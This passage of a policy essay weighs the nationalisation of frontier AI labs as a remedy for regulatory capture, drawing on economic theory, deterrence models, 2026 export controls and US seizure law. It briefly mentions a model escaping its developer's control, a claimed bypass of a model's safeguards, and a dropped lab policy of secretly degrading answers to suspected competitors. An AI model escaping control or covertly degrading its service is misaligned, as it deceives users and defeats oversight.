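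OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) has the same tendency. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office. But the office could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the requirement would be effective only if the office had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. In Massachusetts that summer, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue companies for violations. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision, according to Axios.

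Most of the political spending also favours lighter rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and Andreessen's venture capital firm. It wants a single national framework to replace state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about a fifth of what Leading the Future's backers had promised at its launch.

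For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that gave too much weight to some goals and too little to others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems legislators discuss. Warnings about catastrophe can shape that agenda without excluding any competitor, if they draw attention away from harms that would be expensive for the labs to fix.

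Brockman has supported both kinds of lobbying. He put his name to the proposal for limits on superintelligence and helped fund the campaign against state AI laws. He may sincerely hold both positions, since a person can want one strict national rule instead of fifty state ones. But if the campaign removed the state laws and Congress passed nothing in their place, the labs would have escaped regulation without shutting out any competitor, and the conditional as worded would not apply to them.

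## Why public ownership instead of regulation

Even if a lab met every condition in the test for capture, the government would still need a reason to take it over. Governments usually respond to a company with too much market power by regulating it, taxing it or breaking it up. The proposal's argument for going further is that the labs' claim to their economic rent looks weak whether or not their warnings are true.

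### The dilemma

The argument has five premises:

1. Either advanced AI is so dangerous that only a few organisations should build it, or it is not.
2. If it is not, the restriction should not exist.
3. If it is, the restriction gives the few permitted labs a monopoly that the state protects.
4. The profits and power that come from a state-protected monopoly should belong to the public.
5. Only public ownership can transfer both to the public.

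If all five are true, the government should either repeal the restriction or nationalise the labs.

Premise 1 leaves out the possibility that AI is dangerous enough to justify precautions but not exclusion. A law could let anyone who passes a safety test build advanced AI, and the number of labs would then depend on how many could afford the work and pass. That number might still be small. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Konwinski, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. But a market with few companies because the product is expensive is a different problem from one closed by law. The premise also leaves out uncertainty. A legislature that does not know how dangerous AI is might reasonably restrict it for two years while finding out.

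Premise 2 is hard to dispute when a restriction rests entirely on the danger. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro took this view on Econlib of the licences that Altman requested in 2023. They argued that the cost of computing already made it difficult to enter the market, that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible", and that the licences should be refused. A restriction that lobbyists won by citing a false danger could still protect people from a real one, but only by luck, and legislators could write a better rule against the real danger.

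If the labs' warnings about AI are false, the remedy is to repeal the rules they were used to justify. This argument supports nationalisation only if the warnings are true. That is awkward for a proposal that began as an answer to manipulation, because a lab that told the truth would lose its independence, while one that exaggerated would lose only a regulatory privilege.

Premise 3 is only partly true, because three or four permitted labs could still compete on price. *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) makes a similar point about tariffs, which shut out foreign companies but need not create a monopoly if the home market has room for many firms. Tariffs do make monopoly more likely, because a few companies can fix prices more easily than many can. The rent from an AI restriction would therefore depend on how many labs remained in the market and how closely the government let them cooperate.

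Premise 4 needs defending because governments often create monopolies and leave the profits in private hands, as they do with patents. Friedman accepts patents because inventors would struggle to get paid if everyone could copy their work, and the labs could make the same argument about the billions they have spent. But a patent covers one invention for a fixed period and requires the inventor to publish it, whereas a safety restriction might protect a lab indefinitely, even from rivals that use different methods, without requiring it to publish anything. The labs may deserve a return on their research, but that doesn't entitle them to all the profit they make from the exclusion of rivals.

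The original owners may also have sold their claim to the rent by the time the government acts. When Friedman was writing, the right to run one taxi in New York sold for $20,000 to $25,000, because the city limited the number of taxis. A driver who paid that price got no windfall, because an earlier holder had already collected it. If a lab won a restriction and then listed its shares, new investors would also pay for the expected rent through the share price. Taking their shares without compensation would punish them more than the people who had lobbied.

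The labs' power is a stronger argument for public ownership than their profits. Whoever controls the few permitted labs decides who may use the technology and on what terms, and voters did not choose the labs' directors. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly degrade the company's answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks its main mistake was to assume that the decision belonged to the company. However, Konwinski wants this power spread widely, and nationalisation would transfer it to a single holder, the state.

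### The older dispute over monopoly

Premise 5, that only public ownership will work, has a respectable history among free-market economists. In a 1934 essay collected in *Economic Policy for a Free Society*, the Chicago economist Henry Simons called public regulation of private monopoly "at best, an anomalous arrangement, tolerable only as a temporary expedient". He wanted the state to take over and run companies in industries where competition could not work, such as railways and local utilities.

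Simons objected that half-hearted regulation served nobody, while thorough regulation would leave the private owners with almost nothing to do. He also thought that politics favoured organised producers over unorganised consumers, which anticipated Stigler's theory of capture by almost forty years. His main example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Simons considered it unusually competent and scrupulous, yet freight rates under its control stayed disastrously rigid during the Depression.

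For most industries, though, Simons wanted the government to break up giant corporations and prosecute anyone who restrained trade, rather than nationalise them. Apart from utilities, he saw no reasonable excuse for a corporation worth a hundred million dollars. Even allowing for inflation, that is well under 1 percent of what OpenAI was worth in March 2026. He also feared that extensive state ownership would concentrate political power. Applied to AI, his approach would support nationalisation only if competition could not work.

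Friedman knew this argument and reached a different conclusion. He wrote that when technology makes a single producer the natural outcome, a country has to choose between private monopoly, public monopoly and public regulation, and that "all three are bad". Simons preferred public ownership because he strongly disliked American regulation, while the German economist Walter Eucken disliked Germany's public railways so much that he preferred regulation. Friedman concluded "reluctantly" that private monopoly, where tolerable, might be the least of the evils.

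Friedman's reason was that technology changes faster than governments do, so he expected an unregulated private monopoly to give way more easily than a regulated or public one. Nineteenth-century American railways faced little competition, but road and air transport later gave customers alternatives. By then the Interstate Commerce Commission had turned from protecting the public against the railways to protecting the railways against trucks. Public ownership had a similar problem in Britain, which at first put trucking into the state monopoly when it nationalised its railways. Friedman made an exception for essential services whose owners had considerable monopoly power, where regulation or public ownership might be less harmful.

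Friedman tolerated private monopoly because newcomers could eventually undermine it. That reasoning fits AI better than it fit railways, because models lose their lead within months. But it does not defend a lab that a restriction protects from newcomers. Friedman preferred private monopoly to public monopoly or regulation only where the monopoly arose from technology. Where the state itself supports a monopoly, he says the first and most urgent step is to withdraw the support.

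Friedman also objects to a state monopoly that depends on a ban. He argues that a government might be justified in running a post office, but not in making it illegal for anyone else to carry mail. By the same reasoning, a national AI lab with a legal monopoly would be unjustified unless the danger of the technology warranted the ban. Friedman does accept that the state may act when one person's conduct harms others who cannot charge for the damage, as with pollution, and releasing a dangerous model is that kind of conduct. He would still count the threat to freedom against any intervention, and that threat is large when the government would control a technology that people use to write, research and argue.

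### What changes when the state is the owner

Neither economist explained exactly why a company would behave differently under a public owner, but later work does. Suppose, for example, that a lab has finished a model and can either release it now or spend six weeks testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. The delay would cost the lab $600 million in profit. The test would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm, which is the harm from each possible disaster multiplied by its probability, then added together. Testing would leave society $400 million better off, but the lab would bear the cost and get little of the benefit.

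In *Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987), David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz describe conditions under which ownership would make no difference. The government pays a company exactly what its actions are worth to society, so the company's interest matches the public's. It also auctions the right to be paid this way, so competing bidders give up their expected profit in advance. In the example, the government would pay $1 billion for a genuine test, and the lab would choose to run it. The $400 million left over would return to the treasury through the auction, so a state-owned lab ordered to run the test could do no better.

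The result assumes that the government knows what the test is worth and will keep its promise to pay, and that several bidders know equally little about their future costs and do not mind risk. In AI, nobody can put a reliable figure on the harm, the labs know more than the government about their own models, and few companies could bid. Ownership therefore matters, and Sappington and Stiglitz argue that the main difference is how easily the government can intervene when something unexpected happens. If researchers discovered a new danger, a minister could order a state lab to test for it the next day, but could cancel the test just as easily. With a private lab, the government might need a new law to require the test.

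Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, start from the premise that every contract leaves gaps. They wrote mainly about private prisons, but they note that a regulation works like an incomplete contract, so their reasoning also applies to regulation. In their model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Improving quality adds a benefit worth *β(i)*, after its costs. The contract doesn't cover either kind of change, so the owner decides whether to make it.

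The table shows the return on one more unit of each kind of effort. The prime marks the gain or loss from that extra unit. The manager keeps working until the return on one more unit falls to its cost.

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | *c′ − b′* | *β′* |
| Return to a private owner | *c′* | *½β′* |
| Return to a public employee | *½λ(c′ − b′)* | *½λβ′* |

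Private owners keep every dollar they save and ignore the damage *b*, so they cut costs too much. They also improve quality too little, because they have to bargain with the government for payment and get only half the gain. A public employee needs the government's permission to cut costs, so the decision takes the damage into account. But the employee gets an even smaller reward for good ideas. The symbol *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the employee.

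Suppose the law requires the lab to test for biological risks but does not say how thoroughly. A private lab could replace the six-week test with a token one, save $600 million and stay within the law. The manager of a state lab would have to ask the government, which should refuse because the public would lose $1 billion. Suppose also that someone could invent a better test worth $100 million. A private lab would get $50 million of that by bargaining. If *λ* were 0.4, a state employee would get $20 million, so they would have less reason to invent it.

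The formal model assumes that cost-cutting never does more harm than it saves, though Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in reality. In the example, the harm exceeds the savings, which strengthens the case for a public owner. Hart and colleagues favour public ownership when cutting costs does a lot of damage and innovation matters little, or when public employees have as much reason to innovate as private ones. AI meets only the condition about damage, because innovation matters enormously and a government would probably reward it less.

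Their examples also support private ownership in some cases and public ownership in others. They would leave weapons manufacturing to private companies, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and private ownership gives companies a valuable incentive to design better ones. They would keep nuclear weapons and armed forces public, because a private owner could hold the country to ransom. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting, and by then it could be too late. A lab that sells well-tested models resembles the weapons manufacturer, but a lab running millions of AI agents that nobody else could stop would be more like the private army.

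Competition does not remove the difference between public and private ownership. It makes private companies protect quality when customers can judge a service and switch to a competitor. But the victims of a biological attack aided by an AI model need not be customers of the lab that built it, and customers might even prefer a lab that released its model six weeks earlier.

The argument so far has assumed that the government wants what is good for the public. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), drop that assumption. In their model, politicians want political benefits such as jobs for supporters, while managers want profit. The two sides bargain, using subsidies and bribes. If they can trade favours freely, it makes no difference who controls the company.

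Suppose a president wants to delay the model until after an election because it will put voters out of work, but would allow its release in return for favours worth $200 million. The delay would again cost the lab $600 million. If the lab controls the release, it releases the model. If the president controls it, the lab pays between $200 million and $600 million for permission and then releases the model. Control affects who pays whom but not whether the model is released, and neither side considers the $1 billion of harm to the public. Shleifer and Vishny show that, if the two sides can trade favours freely enough, even transferring the profits to the treasury does not change the decision.

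When politicians and managers cannot bribe each other, it matters who controls a company, and politicians who control one use it for their own ends. They especially like monopolies, which can employ many supporters and set whatever price suits the government. Shleifer and Vishny point out that Finland's state alcohol monopoly charged monopoly prices. A politician in charge of a state lab might run the safety test, or might skip it to announce a new model before an election. Shleifer and Vishny assume these selfish aims rather than deriving them from how elections work, so their model is more useful for working out what a self-interested government would do with a lab than for predicting whether a particular government would be self-interested.

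### Other remedies for capture

Ownership can therefore improve safety decisions when the rules are vague and the government wants to protect the public. This does not yet show that the government should nationalise labs in response to a captured restriction, because it has at least five cheaper remedies.

**Refusing the restriction** removes the rent at its source, and the government does not have to buy anything. The government could still address safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by competing private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

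The voluntary design makes exclusion less likely, though customers might insist on certificates that small companies could not afford. But the most reckless developer has the least reason to join. Competing certifiers might also lower their standards to attract labs, a risk that Ball recognises and tries to guard against. Public ownership would be better than refusal only if a single careless developer could do so much harm that the law had to keep most people out.

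Under antitrust law, a court can stop labs from fixing prices, block a merger or split up a company. But the US Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not punish companies for lobbying, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The leading case involved railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers. A lab that won a restriction on its competitors through ordinary lobbying would not have broken antitrust law, and a court could not strike down the restriction on antitrust grounds.

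Splitting up the protected labs would create more competition between them, but it would also put more organisations in charge of dangerous models, which the restriction was meant to prevent. The same problem arises with agreements to slow down. Friedman calls companies that break a price-fixing cartel "public benefactors" because they bring prices down, but if labs agree to a pause for good safety reasons, the company that breaks it may cause an accident. Antitrust is the better remedy when labs have closed the market through their own conduct, but it does much less when Congress has closed it for them.

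The government could license anyone who met a published standard, make established labs pass the same tests, and pay for the testing. This would keep the safety rule but remove most of the privilege it gives established labs.

Much of regulation's effect depends on who writes the standard. Friedman complained that building unions or contractors generally controlled the local building codes that were supposed to protect the public. Labs could similarly recommend tests that suited their own models. An independent testing office would help, but it could not solve dangers that grow with the number of labs, for instance because each lab is another target for thieves or adds pressure to release early. It also could not test for dangers that nobody can describe well enough. Under public ownership, the state could limit the number of labs without enriching private owners, and could give labs direct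 orders about dangers it could not write rules for.

**Taxing the rent.** The government might tax unusually high profits or auction a limited number of licences. In the earlier example of a $10 billion rent, a 90 percent tax would still leave the lab with $1 billion a year, enough to justify a good deal of lobbying. The government would also have to separate profit due to the restriction from profit due to better models. A lab could make this harder by spending its gains on salaries and computing, then reporting a loss.

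A government that nationalises a lab still has to measure the rent, because it must decide what to pay the owners. If investors expected the $10 billion in yearly rent to continue and valued the lab at fifteen times its yearly profit, the restriction would add $150 billion to the price. A government that paid full market value would therefore be paying shareholders for their future rent. Public ownership recovers that money only if compensation excludes the value the restriction added, and calculating that value is as difficult as designing the tax. The main advantage of ownership over a tax is that it lets the government decide when a model is safe to release.

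The government could create a public option, leaving the labs in private hands and competing with them, as advocates of public AI propose. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, describe several versions, including a national AI agency, library-like organisations that give people access to a range of models, and a public service similar to a public bank. They present public AI as an alternative to regulation but also as a complement, because a government that builds AI learns how to regulate it.

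Public ownership would address legislators' dependence on the labs for evidence, a cause of capture that the other remedies leave in place. A public team that trained and tested similar models could give legislators a second opinion and tell them what a safety test costs. If its models were good and it charged only what they cost to run, private labs would also find it harder to overcharge. This arrangement would pass Friedman's post-office test as long as the government did not ban the public team's competitors.

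Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI risks irrelevance unless it can compete with private alternatives. Rising training costs have made this harder since 2023. Konwinski proposes an open research commons, in which researchers at many institutions would share computing and models paid for with public and philanthropic money. Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead researchers to ideas the labs overlook. This may happen, but it is a weak basis for a policy. A public option could save money by starting from an open-weight model, since the best of these are only about six months behind the leading private models. Such a model would probably be good enough to hold down prices for ordinary work and to check many of the labs' claims, but not to reveal what the newest private model can do.

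The choice between a public option and a takeover again depends on how many organisations can safely build frontier models, because a public option adds another. Taking over an existing lab makes more sense if the safe number is very small, or if chips and researchers are so scarce that a public lab could never catch up. A public option also leaves the private labs free to release models early and lobby for new protections, but it is easier to abandon if it fails.

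### Can a captured state run a lab?

All these comparisons assume that the government could run a lab. But the proposal starts from a government that has already given in to lobbyists. If it cannot write a fair licensing rule, it seems optimistic to expect it to manage a company as complicated as an AI lab.

Simons wrote that people put up with regulation on the "dubious assumption" that governments are better at regulating companies than at operating them. A study of prisons by Hart and colleagues gives his doubt some support. The US immigration service hired a private company, ESMOR, to run a detention centre in New Jersey. ESMOR told its guards not to share information with government officials on site, and in some instances it broke its contract, which the service did not do all it could to enforce. A government that ran the centre itself would still have needed competent staff, but it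 would at least not have faced a contractor with a financial reason to hide things.

Whether public ownership helps depends on why the government was weak. If officials approved a bad restriction because only the lab understood the technology, ownership would give them access to its records and authority over its experts. The experts would still know more than the officials, but they would no longer be working to enrich shareholders. If the cause was the lab's campaign money, nationalisation would remove one donor, but chipmakers, cloud companies and contractors would still have reasons to lobby, and some would now be selling to the state lab.

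Public ownership would make matters worse if politicians had wanted the restriction for their own purposes. They might value a protected industry because it creates jobs in politically important districts or because its companies owe them favours. Hart and colleagues similarly distinguish corruption, which leads governments to hand too much to private companies, from patronage, which leads them to keep too much for themselves. A country where companies bribe officials has more reason to prefer public ownership than one where officials use public jobs to reward supporters. Capture by lobbying is closer to corruption, but a government can suffer from both corruption and patronage.

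A defender of nationalisation could reply that it requires one act of political will, while regulators must resist the industry every year. A scandal or an accident might make Congress determined enough for a few months to take over a lab, even if it lacked the patience to supervise one for decades. This is plausible, but somebody would still need the patience to supervise the state lab afterwards. The takeover would also have to pass the same legislature that passed the restriction, against a company that had already won there. A legislature that could defeat the lab on nationalisation could almost certainly defeat it on repeal, which would cost far less, so nationalisation is worth the additional difficulty only if repeal would be dangerous.

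## Nationalisation as a threat: deterring capture or silencing honest warnings

The conditional could be useful even if the government never took over a lab. On this second reading, the government threatens to nationalise any lab that wins protection from competitors, to deter labs from asking for it. If the threat worked, the market would stay open and the state would not have to buy or run a lab.

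### What a deterrent needs

Labs can avoid a takeover only if they know what conduct would trigger it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer objected that Washington should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head" without indicating when it might drop. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes them predicting that companies would "slow-walk new models". A vague threat of nationalisation would probably have the same effect, and labs would learn to keep officials happy rather than leave their competitors alone.

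Owners also have to believe the threat. Karp, Palantir's chief executive, predicted in June that full nationalisation would come within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). But in March he had said that nationalisation would follow if Silicon Valley both took away white-collar jobs and let down the military (Fortune, 2026). Those concerns are different from regulatory capture, so executives who believed him would settle their differences with the Pentagon but could keep lobbying against open models.

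Finally, the takeover has to cost the owners something, which depends on what the state pays them.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab is worth 100 to its owners, or 130 with a restriction that shuts out rivals. If the lab asks for the restriction, the government nationalises it with probability *q* and pays the owners 80. Otherwise the government grants the restriction. On average, asking yields

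130(1 − *q*) + 80*q* = 130 − 50*q*

Staying quiet yields 100, so the threat deters a lab that cares only about profit if the chance of a takeover, *q*, is above 0.6. If *q* is 0.5, asking still yields 105, and the lab will ask.

If the state pays the full 100, asking yields 130 − 30*q*. That never falls below 100, even when a takeover is certain, so fair compensation removes the deterrent. This is a serious problem in the United States, where the Constitution requires just compensation for property that the government takes.

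Now take an honest lab that would gain nothing from the restriction, perhaps because the rule would cost it as much in delays as it gained in customers. It asks for the rule only because it believes the danger is real. If the government cannot tell it from the opportunist, and compensation is 80, speaking yields

100(1 − *q*) + 80*q* = 100 − 20*q*

The honest lab loses by warning whenever *q* is above zero. When *q* is 0.3, it loses 6 by speaking, while the opportunist still gains 15 by lobbying. A moderate threat may therefore stop the honest lab from warning while the opportunist continues to lobby.

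The table shows how the result changes with compensation. The last column shows how much the honest lab loses by giving a warning when the threat is just strong enough to stop the opportunist.

| Compensation | Probability needed to deter the opportunist | Cost to the honest lab at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 23 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 19 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 12 |
| 95 | 0.86 | 4 |
| 100 | No probability is enough | 0 |

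Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing. That threat would be the easiest to make effective, because about a one-in-four chance of its being carried out would be enough, but it would also harm honest labs the most. A small, almost certain penalty would harm them much less, but a government would struggle most to convince labs that a penalty was almost certain. Paying Anthropic's owners 95 percent of its June valuation of $965 billion would cost more than $900 billion, and investors might reasonably doubt that Congress would spend it.

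An honest lab might speak anyway. With compensation at 80, the threat works as intended only if *q* is above 0.6 and the honest owners would give up more than 12 percent of their company to have the danger heard. For Anthropic, that would be about $116 billion. Some founders may be public-spirited enough to accept that loss, but a pension fund that holds shares is less likely to.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

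The example assumes that every lab that escapes nationalisation gets its restriction, but lobbying often fails. If the lab had a one-in-three chance of getting the rule, a *q* above 0.33 would deter it. Congress has not enacted any of the exclusive rules that labs have asked for, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

It also assumes that a quiet lab is safe. Suppose the government might nationalise even a lab that never lobbied, with a probability of 0.5, for some other reason. Staying quiet would then yield only 90, and *q* would have to exceed 0.8 to deter the opportunist. If owners came to share Karp's certainty, no threat would deter them, because silence would not protect them.

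Founders may value control more than money. If losing control would feel to a founder like losing a further 30, asking would yield 130 − 60*q* even with full compensation, and a *q* above 0.5 would deter it. So a fair price does not always remove the deterrent. But an honest founder would feel the same loss, so giving a warning would now carry an expected loss of 30*q* instead of none.

How much a founder would mind nationalisation probably depends on who took over. In September 2026 Amodei said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, but he suggested joint governance rather than sole government control (Bolt, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). Ordinary shareholders have little control to lose, but they would bear most of the financial penalty. They do not write Anthropic's essays or choose most of its board, so they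 could not stop the lobbying.

The weakest assumption may be that an honest lab gains nothing by warning. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that both companies were repeating old calls for restraint just as they prepared to sell shares. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the labs also appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. If a warning added 5 to an honest lab's value, the lab could profitably keep warning until *q* reached 0.2.

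Warnings can also lose a company support. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei in October to complain of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share listing, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that even officials and lawmakers who favour AI wished the founders of AI companies would keep quiet and build their products safely. They object to the warnings themselves, whether or not a lab wants protection from competitors. A government could easily use a loosely worded threat of nationalisation against statements it disliked.

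### Anthropic's warnings and the June controls

No government has threatened to nationalise labs for seeking restrictions, so nobody can test the model directly. The closest evidence is a Financial Times analysis published in June 2026, shortly after the export controls. The newspaper compared how often Anthropic and OpenAI had spoken of risk that year in their official statements and social media posts, and in articles by the companies or their chief executives.

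About 5 in every 1,000 words used by Anthropic and Amodei related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). In raw counts reported by Digital Today, Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and OpenAI 30 times. The counts were 128 and 10 for "vulnerability", and 121 and 33 for "safeguard".

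Critics concluded that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said Amodei was "reaping what he sowed". An administration official told Politico that a company could not say its product might destroy the world and expect the government to stay out of it. *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment, uses that remark to argue that Anthropic's campaigning harmed the whole industry.

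The official's remark is some evidence that the warnings mattered, but the word counts add little. They cover only two companies and one decision. They also don't distinguish warnings from advertising, since a company can use the word "vulnerability" to promote a model that finds software flaws, such as Mythos. The model's abilities could explain both the warnings and the government's interest in it.

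Officials also gave a more specific reason for the controls. One told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). On this account, the government acted because Anthropic had worried too little about the risks. Relations were already bad, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. EFF, a digital-rights group, left open whether the controls were a punishment or "simply a misguided security measure".

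OpenAI's experience also weakens the critics' claim. OpenAI had spoken of risk far less than Anthropic, yet within two weeks the administration asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Decker blames Anthropic for this too. Decker may be right, but if Anthropic's warnings also explain restrictions on a company that gave far fewer, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the claim.

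The export controls did not silence the labs either. Amodei published both essays on pacing after the controls, and VandeHei and Allen describe the leading labs' calls for limits in November as louder than before. This counts against the prediction that honest labs fall silent at the slightest threat. But an export control is much less severe than the loss of the company, and nobody can count any warnings that executives withheld.

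### Ways to protect honest warnings

A government could combine the threat with protected disclosure. A law would name an office to which labs and their employees could report dangers, and would forbid the government from using such a report as grounds for a takeover. Employees' reports would be especially useful because employees often know as much as the executives and have less to gain from a restriction. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described how that week's warnings from Anthropic insiders affected Congress, where one House Democrat wanted to "act with urgency".

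Company whistleblowing policies offer only part of this protection, because even a good policy that stops a company from punishing an employee can't stop the state from nationalising it. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* urged Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done.

Labs would also need clear instructions about what to report and when. Amodei met President Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents on government websites. The company told officials on 8 October, and one official complained to Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies after completing its reviews. AI companies say the reporting process is not straightforward, and a fixed deadline would have settled most of this argument.

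A lab could exploit protected disclosure by putting its request for an exclusive rule inside a protected report. The law could mostly prevent this by protecting test results and accounts of incidents but not proposals for legislation. A lab might still report only the dangers of its competitors' products.

The more promising change is to tie the trigger to whether a rule shuts out competitors instead of to anything a lab has said. The government would consider a takeover only after such a rule had passed, no matter who had asked for it. Suppose a warning raises the chance of such a rule by 10 percentage points, and a takeover then follows with probability *q*. With compensation at 80, an honest lab's expected loss from the warning is 2*q* instead of 20*q*. The loss is zero if the warning leads only to a rule that any competent developer can meet. The opportunist still wants the exclusive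 rule only if *q* is below 0.6, so the threat deters it as strongly as before.

A trigger based on effect would also suit the dispute over open-weight models. A trigger based on speech would make it dangerous for Amodei to repeat the technical point, reported by Axios, that developers cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. He could make that point freely if the trigger were based on effect, and the government would ask whether the resulting rule kept open models off the market.

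It would also catch private lobbying. In October, two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, asked the administration how its rules for testing new models had become voluntary. An early draft had required a 60-day government evaluation and allowed officials to block a model. *共和党斥AI危险论*, a Chinese-language report by 李, says the senators cited press reports that the government dropped the mandatory version after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If the press reports are right, the executives wanted a weaker rule, but labs could ask for an exclusive one just as privately. A trigger based on speech would miss such requests and punish only companies that made their case in public.

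The change would create new difficulties. A lab that had opposed a rule could lose its independence along with the lab that sought the rule. Every established lab would have a reason to fight rules that excluded competitors, even when the danger justified them. Somebody would also have to decide whether a rule excluded more competitors than safety required. Owners would still have nothing to fear from nationalisation if the government paid them a fair price.

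## What a takeover would require: legal power, money, staff and computing

A threat of nationalisation works only if the government could carry it out. To take over a lab and keep it useful, the United States would need legal authority, money to pay the owners, researchers willing to stay, and access to computers that mostly belong to other companies. It would have to protect the models from theft and decide what to do about the developers it had not taken over. Because this proposal makes the takeover depend on regulatory capture, somebody would also have to establish that capture had occurred. At the end of 2026 the government could borrow the money and probably secure the computing, but the other preconditions were missing or doubtful.

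### Legal power

A president almost certainly could not nationalise a lab by order. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. The seizure was mild, in that the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, dividends could continue, and the order promised to return the mills once national defence allowed. The companies sued anyway, and eight weeks after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against Truman.

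In his opinion for the Court, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures in emergencies. Black also rejected Truman's claim to inherent power as chief executive and commander in chief, writing that taking property to stop labour disputes from halting production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Congress, he wrote, "can authorize the taking of private property for public use".

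Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power is strongest with the support of Congress and weakest against its wishes. Congress has passed no law about nationalising AI labs. In an emergency, such as a model escaping its developer's control, a president might therefore persuade a court to let the government hold a lab for a few weeks. Permanent ownership would be much harder to defend, since Truman lost even though he meant to give the mills back.

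People who want a takeover often point to the Defense Production Act, as Ackerman does. Title II of the act once provided roughly the power they need, letting the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. In 1952 the government called the seizure procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the steel crisis. Congress let Title II lapse on 30 June 1953, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) told a House committee.

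The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what the Defense Production Act still allows. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. Title III authorises loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, such as voluntary agreements with industry. An order under Title I could make a lab serve the Pentagon first, but it could not replace the lab's board or transfer its shares.

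The act's funds are also tiny compared with a lab's value. Its main fund can normally carry over no more than $750 million each year, which would buy less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic. Congress added a separate $1 billion in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that in October the administration was spending that money on a gas pipeline and power lines. Congress may also narrow the act. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and put conditions on using the act's money to buy shares.

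In 1952 the Court also mentioned a second statute that allowed seizures, the Selective Service Act of 1948. A provision of that act, still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. A lab could avoid seizure by filling the order. Even after a seizure, the government could use the plant but would not own the company.

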